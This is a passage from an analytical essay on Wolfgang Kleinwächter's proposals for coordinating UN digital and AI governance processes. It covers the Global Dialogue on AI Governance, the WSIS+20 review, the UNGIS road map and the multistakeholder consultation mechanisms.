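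Kleinwächter probably took the idea of liaisons from ICANN, where he sat on the board. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, he describes how ICANN's committee of governments exchanges liaisons with its other groups. The arrangement would cost little, and a non-voting liaison would be less of a threat to the Panel's independence. But the MAG mainly prepares a conference programme, while the Panel assesses research. The Dialogue is where governments discuss what to do about that research, so a link with its co-chairs would probably do more to connect the two policy debates.

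### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries took part, according to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES. The Panel presented its preliminary report, warning that policymakers need evidence before they act but may not get it until it is too late.

Kleinwächter reports that participants looked for common ground on testing, risks and standards, especially where children are concerned. A central demand was that humans should keep the final say in areas such as law enforcement, health care and military uses of AI. (The last is surprising, because the Dialogue's mandate does not cover the military.)

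He also reports that participants criticised the fragmentation of AI discussions and called for a "dialogue of dialogues". The organisers had anticipated this, and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists a 90-minute plenary session with that title in the official programme. In Brussels he had hoped people would discuss AI and the WSIS follow-up together. The WSIS Forum was a separate event, though it took place in Geneva the same week, which saved some delegates a second trip.

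*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) gives some evidence against the fear that a new venue would push developing countries aside. The Dialogue's co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, and more than half of the written suggestions during the preparations came from Asia and Africa. But Asia includes rich countries too, and sending in a suggestion takes far less effort than following half a dozen processes all year.

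Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, have a different complaint from Kleinwächter's. They argue that researchers and civil society groups have already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the Dialogue has no authority to make companies or governments address them. They want it to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits. Moving the discussion to the IGF would not help, since the IGF has no such authority either. Their proposal for permanent regional processes to help set the Dialogue's priorities is closer to what the IGF can offer, which already has a worldwide network of national and regional forums.

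### The American refusal

The United States stayed away or remained on the margins, which Aneja and Gupta consider a serious weakness given its influence over the AI industry. In September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralised control and global governance of AI". By Kleinwächter's account, Kratsios attacked the Dialogue as a bureaucratic monster at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

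Most UN members took the opposite view. China and the EU countries supported both bodies, and many governments in the Global South hoped they would help close the gap in AI infrastructure. Microsoft, Google and Meta also expressed interest, despite the US government's opposition.

The United States would be unlikely to accept an international discussion of AI policy just because the IGF hosted it, since it objects to international AI governance itself. It reaffirmed its support for the multistakeholder approach in December 2025, but in its AI strategy that July the Trump administration had been sceptical of AI initiatives at ICANN, a multistakeholder organisation, as well as at the UN, the OECD and the G7. Kleinwächter saw signs of a more nuanced American position on AI in an executive order of June 2026, but in a report published that September he still wrote that the government rejected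 the Dialogue. CircleID's *Internet Governance* page describes a later US proposal to prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

### Seven platforms

In his DENIC report on the second quarter of 2026, Kleinwächter counted seven platforms for discussing AI that had "little connection with one another". The table lists the platforms and the contacts he describes.

| Platform | Participants | Contact with the others |
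| --- | --- | --- |
| Global Partnership on AI | 47 members, under the OECD | In February 2026 its ministers referred to the G7 process and the AI summits, but not to the UN's work |
| Hiroshima AI Process | G7 countries | The OECD manages its reports from companies; the G7 has avoided taking a position on the UN process |
| AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 | Selected governments and companies | G7 countries take an active part |
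| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | UN members and other stakeholders | China and the African Union support them |
| Initiatives from the Global South | India, Arab states, the African Union | Some members also belong to the Global Partnership |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), and Russia's activities | China, Russia and partners | China also backs the UN bodies |
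| *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical of May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV | It covers many of the same issues |

The count of seven is imprecise, because an encyclical is a document, "the Global South" covers several unrelated programmes, and the OECD and the G7 work closely together, as Kleinwächter says himself. The real divisions are political. Many African governments see the Global Partnership as a Western instrument and prefer the UN, where seven of the Panel's members are African. Neither a better-organised IGF nor a pair of liaisons would remove that distrust.

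Later events have nevertheless supported his Riyadh warning. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai founding WAICO. By the end of August it had 38 members, none of them Western, and the treaty gives no role to non-state participants. The ITU had announced an "AI for Good Global Commission" two weeks earlier, whose members include presidents, heads of international organisations and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Kleinwächter observed that the commission had no civil society representatives and that its relationship to the UN's own Scientific Panel was unclear.

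## How did he propose to stop UN digital processes from duplicating one another?

Kleinwächter was already writing about overlap in 2024, while governments were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact. The first draft, published that April, proposed new institutions for AI and data, and critics expected a new office in New York to follow up on the compact. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024), he reported their fear that this office would become a "new empire" for digital policy and weaken Geneva institutions, including the IGF secretariat and the ITU.

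He attributed that fear to others. On timing he came closer to a view of his own, writing that there was "no acute need" to adopt a compact in 2024, because WSIS+20 would take up the same subjects a year later. Governments could put the parts they agreed on into the Pact for the Future and leave the disputed institutions to the review. (The passage follows an argument he credits to Konstantin Komaitis and Fiona Alexander, among others, so some of it may be theirs.)

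A single negotiation might have led to a single follow-up process. But it would also have added the decision on the AI bodies to a review that nearly collapsed even without it, at a time when the US government had turned against those bodies.

So far the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which now supports the compact from New York, has not tried to dominate other UN digital processes. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told a July 2025 session that the compact relies on existing mechanisms such as the IGF and the WSIS Forum, according to Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions* (2025). The office also co-leads the compact's main working group with the ITU.

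### New York and Geneva

Geneva hosts the ITU, the IGF secretariat and the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which monitors how UN bodies carry out the WSIS agreements. The General Assembly and DESA are in New York, where governments also run the process for the Sustainable Development Goals. Kleinwächter thinks the two cities have developed different cultures. According to DENIC, the CSTD asked governments in April 2024 to negotiate WSIS+20 in Geneva, but they did so in New York.

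Kleinwächter blames this division for the weak digital content of the development goals. He told the June 2025 consultation that there was "a lot of ignorance in New York" about the WSIS action lines when governments replaced the Millennium Development Goals in 2015. That may be right, but the same governments belong to the UN in both cities. The General Assembly also called for closer alignment between the action lines and the new goals at its ten-year WSIS review in New York that year, but only after it had adopted the goals.

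He proposed writing "Digital Development Goals" when the current development goals expire in 2030. He raised the idea in his outlook for 2025 and again in June, in reply to a US proposal to separate the action lines from the development goals. He did not list any goals on either occasion or explain whether they would replace the existing ones or add to them. The difference matters because Internet access is mostly a means, unlike ending hunger, which is an end in itself. A government could meet a target for connections without improving anyone's health or income. Kleinwächter's observation that every development goal now has a digital component is a better argument for adding digital targets to each goal than for creating a separate set of digital goals.

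### A bigger role for UNGIS

In January 2025, he wrote on CircleID that he hoped WSIS+20 would combine the work on the development goals, the GDC, the action lines and the IGF in a "decentralized but coordinated effort" lasting until the next review in 2035. Each process would keep its own work, so somebody would have to track who was doing what.

By June he saw the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), a network of UN agencies with a secretariat at the ITU, as a possible way to prevent this duplication. Kleinwächter counts 31 members and 21 observers, though the group's own documents give a total of 47. He agreed with Switzerland that UNGIS should have a greater role. They also agreed that it needed an advisory group from business, civil society and the technical community, because only intergovernmental organisations belong to it.

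Governments accepted the first half of this proposal, but the advisory group did not win majority support in New York. In paragraph 121 of the outcome document, which the ITU quotes on its website, governments called for the "continuation and strengthening" of UNGIS, with a chair that rotates every year. They also invited UNGIS to admit more UN bodies and to foster dialogue with other stakeholders.

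Critics object that strengthening UNGIS would give governments a larger role at everyone else's expense. Kleinwächter reports this objection in DENIC's review of the second quarter of 2026 but does not answer it. UNGIS is made up of agency staff, who coordinate programmes and cannot adopt policy for governments. But governments direct the agencies, and some have pressed hardest for control over the Internet at the ITU. Kleinwächter writes in his 2026 outlook on CircleID that in September 2025 Russia proposed asking all ITU members whether a private corporation should manage the Internet's critical resources. Such proposals give people some reason to be wary of a coordinating group run from the ITU, even one with modest powers.

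The ITU itself revived the idea of an outside group. According to the UNGIS meeting summary (2026), on 10 February 2026 it proposed a "multistakeholder consultation group" that would not interfere in how the agencies manage UNGIS, and the participants asked for something light and informal. On 14 May, UNGIS agreed to set up the group. Kleinwächter reports that it was to have 15 to 20 members and meet three times a year online and once at the WSIS Forum.

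The group's online directory now lists 92 members, according to UNGIS, including officials from Portugal and Niger, company founders, academics and many civil society organisations. A group that large can gather opinions from many countries, but will find it much harder to agree on advice. Kleinwächter had described Switzerland's proposed advisory group as a "right hand" for UNGIS, which suggests a few experts working closely with the agencies.

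### A road map and its critics

Governments also asked UNGIS for a plan to bring WSIS and the GDC together. The request came from the CSTD, whose secretary, Angel González Sanz, described it at the July 2025 session. The General Assembly adopted it in paragraph 122 of the outcome document. The request fits Kleinwächter's call for coordination, but he did not originate it.

UNGIS's *Draft Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026) matches subjects in the compact with the WSIS action lines. For instance, it links AI governance, human rights and ethics with five action lines. It also lists the existing bodies, what each can contribute, and a calendar of events up to the compact's review in 2027. Kleinwächter writes that the road map specifies individual activities and is meant to prevent overlap.

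Governments discussed the draft in Geneva on 21 April 2026, and several considered it only a beginning. According to the automatic transcript in CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026), Switzerland asked for a "2.0 version" with clearer responsibilities, detailed timelines and measurable results. The European Union wanted to move "from mapping to implementation". Portugal thought the draft gave parts of the WSIS system a more central role than governments had agreed to.

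The draft was meant to join the work of Geneva and New York. The UN's digital office supported it but pointed out that its calendar included the 2026 AI Dialogue in Geneva and left out the 2027 one in New York. The office also said it was hard to know when to stop listing UN bodies and events that could advance digital cooperation.

The draft leaves similar arrangements in place on both sides, as the table shows.

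| Task | Under WSIS | Under the GDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating UN agencies | UNGIS, with the ITU as secretariat | Working Group on Digital Technologies, led by the ITU and the UN's digital office |
| Recording projects | WSIS Stocktaking, run by the ITU | Digital Cooperation Portal, run by the UN's digital office |
| Planning | Joint road map, followed by one for each action line | Implementation map, presented in 2025 |
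| Next full review | 2035 | 2027 |

The two coordinating groups are the obvious place to save effort, because the ITU helps to run both, and UNESCO and the UN's regional commission for Western Asia hold senior positions in each. Switzerland and Austria asked the groups to cooperate more closely, but merging them would save more time. UNGIS also keeps a third register of projects, set up around 2009 to help agencies avoid duplication. In February 2026 it had to remind members to update their entries.

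### Fewer processes or more?

After the review, Kleinwächter wrote on CircleID that the WSIS architecture "is further growing". He listed eight parts: the action lines, the development goals, the GDC, the IGF, the WSIS Forum, the AI Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and a CSTD working group on data governance. The GDC and the last three, which came from it, date from September 2024 or later. WSIS+20 did not remove or merge any of the eight.

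The review itself added new work, including the road maps and, indirectly, the consultation group. Governments also invited the ITU to set up an internal task force on paying for digital development. The G77 and China had insisted on a task force, while the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom opposed an independent institution. Kleinwächter called the result a reasonable compromise but "a very weak proposal", because the ITU's development branch has been studying gaps in digital infrastructure for more than 30 years. The task force is therefore a fairly clear case of the duplication that governments promised in the same document to avoid.

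Governments more or less followed his advice not to establish new institutions. The additions are small, and two of them, the consultation group and the task force, are part of existing organisations. But coordination also takes time, because an official from a small ministry who wants to follow digital policy at the UN now has to read about the road maps and the consultation group as well as the processes they are supposed to connect.

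Officials had already complained about the growing number of UN digital processes. At the May 2026 EuroDIG meeting, Ana Neves, a Portuguese official who chairs the CSTD, said it caused "a lot of confusion among governments", according to Digital Watch. She said years may pass before officials understand what a process is for. Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission warned that the participants with the most money and staff could dominate the discussion.

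Guilherme Canela of UNESCO gave the best defence of keeping both frameworks. In his view, the GDC supplies the goals and WSIS the means of carrying them out with other stakeholders. He added that this division of roles would happen only if people tried to prevent overlap. The division is less clear than he suggested, because WSIS has goals of its own and the GDC has its own working group, portal and AI meetings.

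Markus Kummer, a Swiss diplomat who helped shape the original WSIS process, was sceptical of the new arrangement as a whole. Monika Ermert of heise online reported in December 2025 that he saw the strengthened IGF as a possible central point of contact, since "Internet governance" in the WSIS sense covers all digital policy. Kleinwächter reads the Tunis definition in a similar way but favours a different hub. The IGF would be easier for outsiders to approach than a network of agencies, but it has no authority over those agencies and so could not stop two of them from running the same training programme. UNGIS has a better chance of doing that if its members are willing to give up some of their work.

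### Separate consultations

Kleinwächter's June 2025 warning of "two parallel processes" was about duplication within the review itself, between the governments' negotiations and the consultations for other stakeholders. He had seen the same split during the GDC talks, when stakeholders made two-minute statements that, by his account, governments largely ignored. He asked for sessions where governments and stakeholders could question each other, and for stakeholders to have the right to follow the negotiations and respond orally or in writing.

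Global Partners Digital (2025) had published similar demands in May. These included, at a minimum, permission to observe every meeting in person and online, and dedicated speaking slots. It cited the rules of the UN Human Rights Council and the ITU as precedents for the speaking slots.

Kleinwächter supported a smaller step, the European Union's proposal for a "sounding board" of people from outside government. He thought it could help draft parts of the outcome document. The co-facilitators created an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board and chose its members from the non-governmental members of the IGF's Advisory Group and Leadership Panel, according to ICANN's *Announcement of Selected Members of the WSIS+20 Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board (IMSB)*. The board worked from July to December 2025, with Vint Cerf as an ex officio member (DotAsia, 2025). Choosing from existing IGF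 bodies was quick, but it meant that the people speaking for outsiders were already well connected.

The board held "office hours", published statements and tried to bring governments into the stakeholder discussions. Kleinwächter thought it was a good idea but had "only limited success". Few governments joined those discussions, and the board could not sit in the negotiating room, even as a silent observer.

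His fear of parallel processes came partly true. By his account, the co-facilitators used stakeholders' comments in the first two revisions of the text, so governments and stakeholders both influenced the same document until early December. But the two groups rarely talked to each other, and in the last nine days only governments could change the wording.

### The São Paulo Guidelines as a test

Kleinwächter wanted the co-facilitators to use the São Paulo Guidelines, which governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups produced at the NetMundial+10 conference in Brazil in April 2024. The document contains 13 guidelines and 12 steps for running a consultation, from defining the issue and identifying who has a stake in it to monitoring what happens afterwards. The first NetMundial conference, in 2014, had agreed on principles but not on procedures. Kleinwächter thinks the lack of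 procedures allowed governments to call almost any consultation multistakeholder, and he calls the guidelines a criterion for measuring how multistakeholder a process is.

Kleinwächter's account of the WSIS+20 review can be checked against several of the 12 steps, though he did not do this himself. The co-facilitators did well at sharing information, preparing drafts and taking account of comments, but poorly on dialogue, since so few governments took part in the stakeholder sessions. The review failed the ninth step, open decision-making, once governments went behind closed doors on 9 December. It also failed the tenth, submitting the final result to the wider community, because even the delegations received the final text only on the morning the high-level meeting opened.

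### Preparing for 2027

Kleinwächter has suggested using the sounding board again when governments review the GDC at the General Assembly session that opens in autumn 2027. In January 2026 he wrote that preparations had to begin that year, and that the secretariats in New York and Geneva could use the preparations to show they were ready to work together.

A new board would need more access than the last one. Silently observing the negotiations might not be enough, because the final compromises of December 2025 came from private consultations. It would probably be more useful for the board to comment on the final draft before its adoption, as the tenth São Paulo step requires.

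The draft road map prepares for the review mostly by setting dates. The UN agencies responsible for the action lines are due to present their own road maps to the CSTD in April 2027, and the WSIS Forum will hold a session on linking the two frameworks in June. UNGIS offers its expertise for the review, but its draft includes no sounding board and no procedure for other stakeholders to take part in the negotiations. For WSIS+20, governments settled the detailed procedure less than nine months before they adopted the outcome document.
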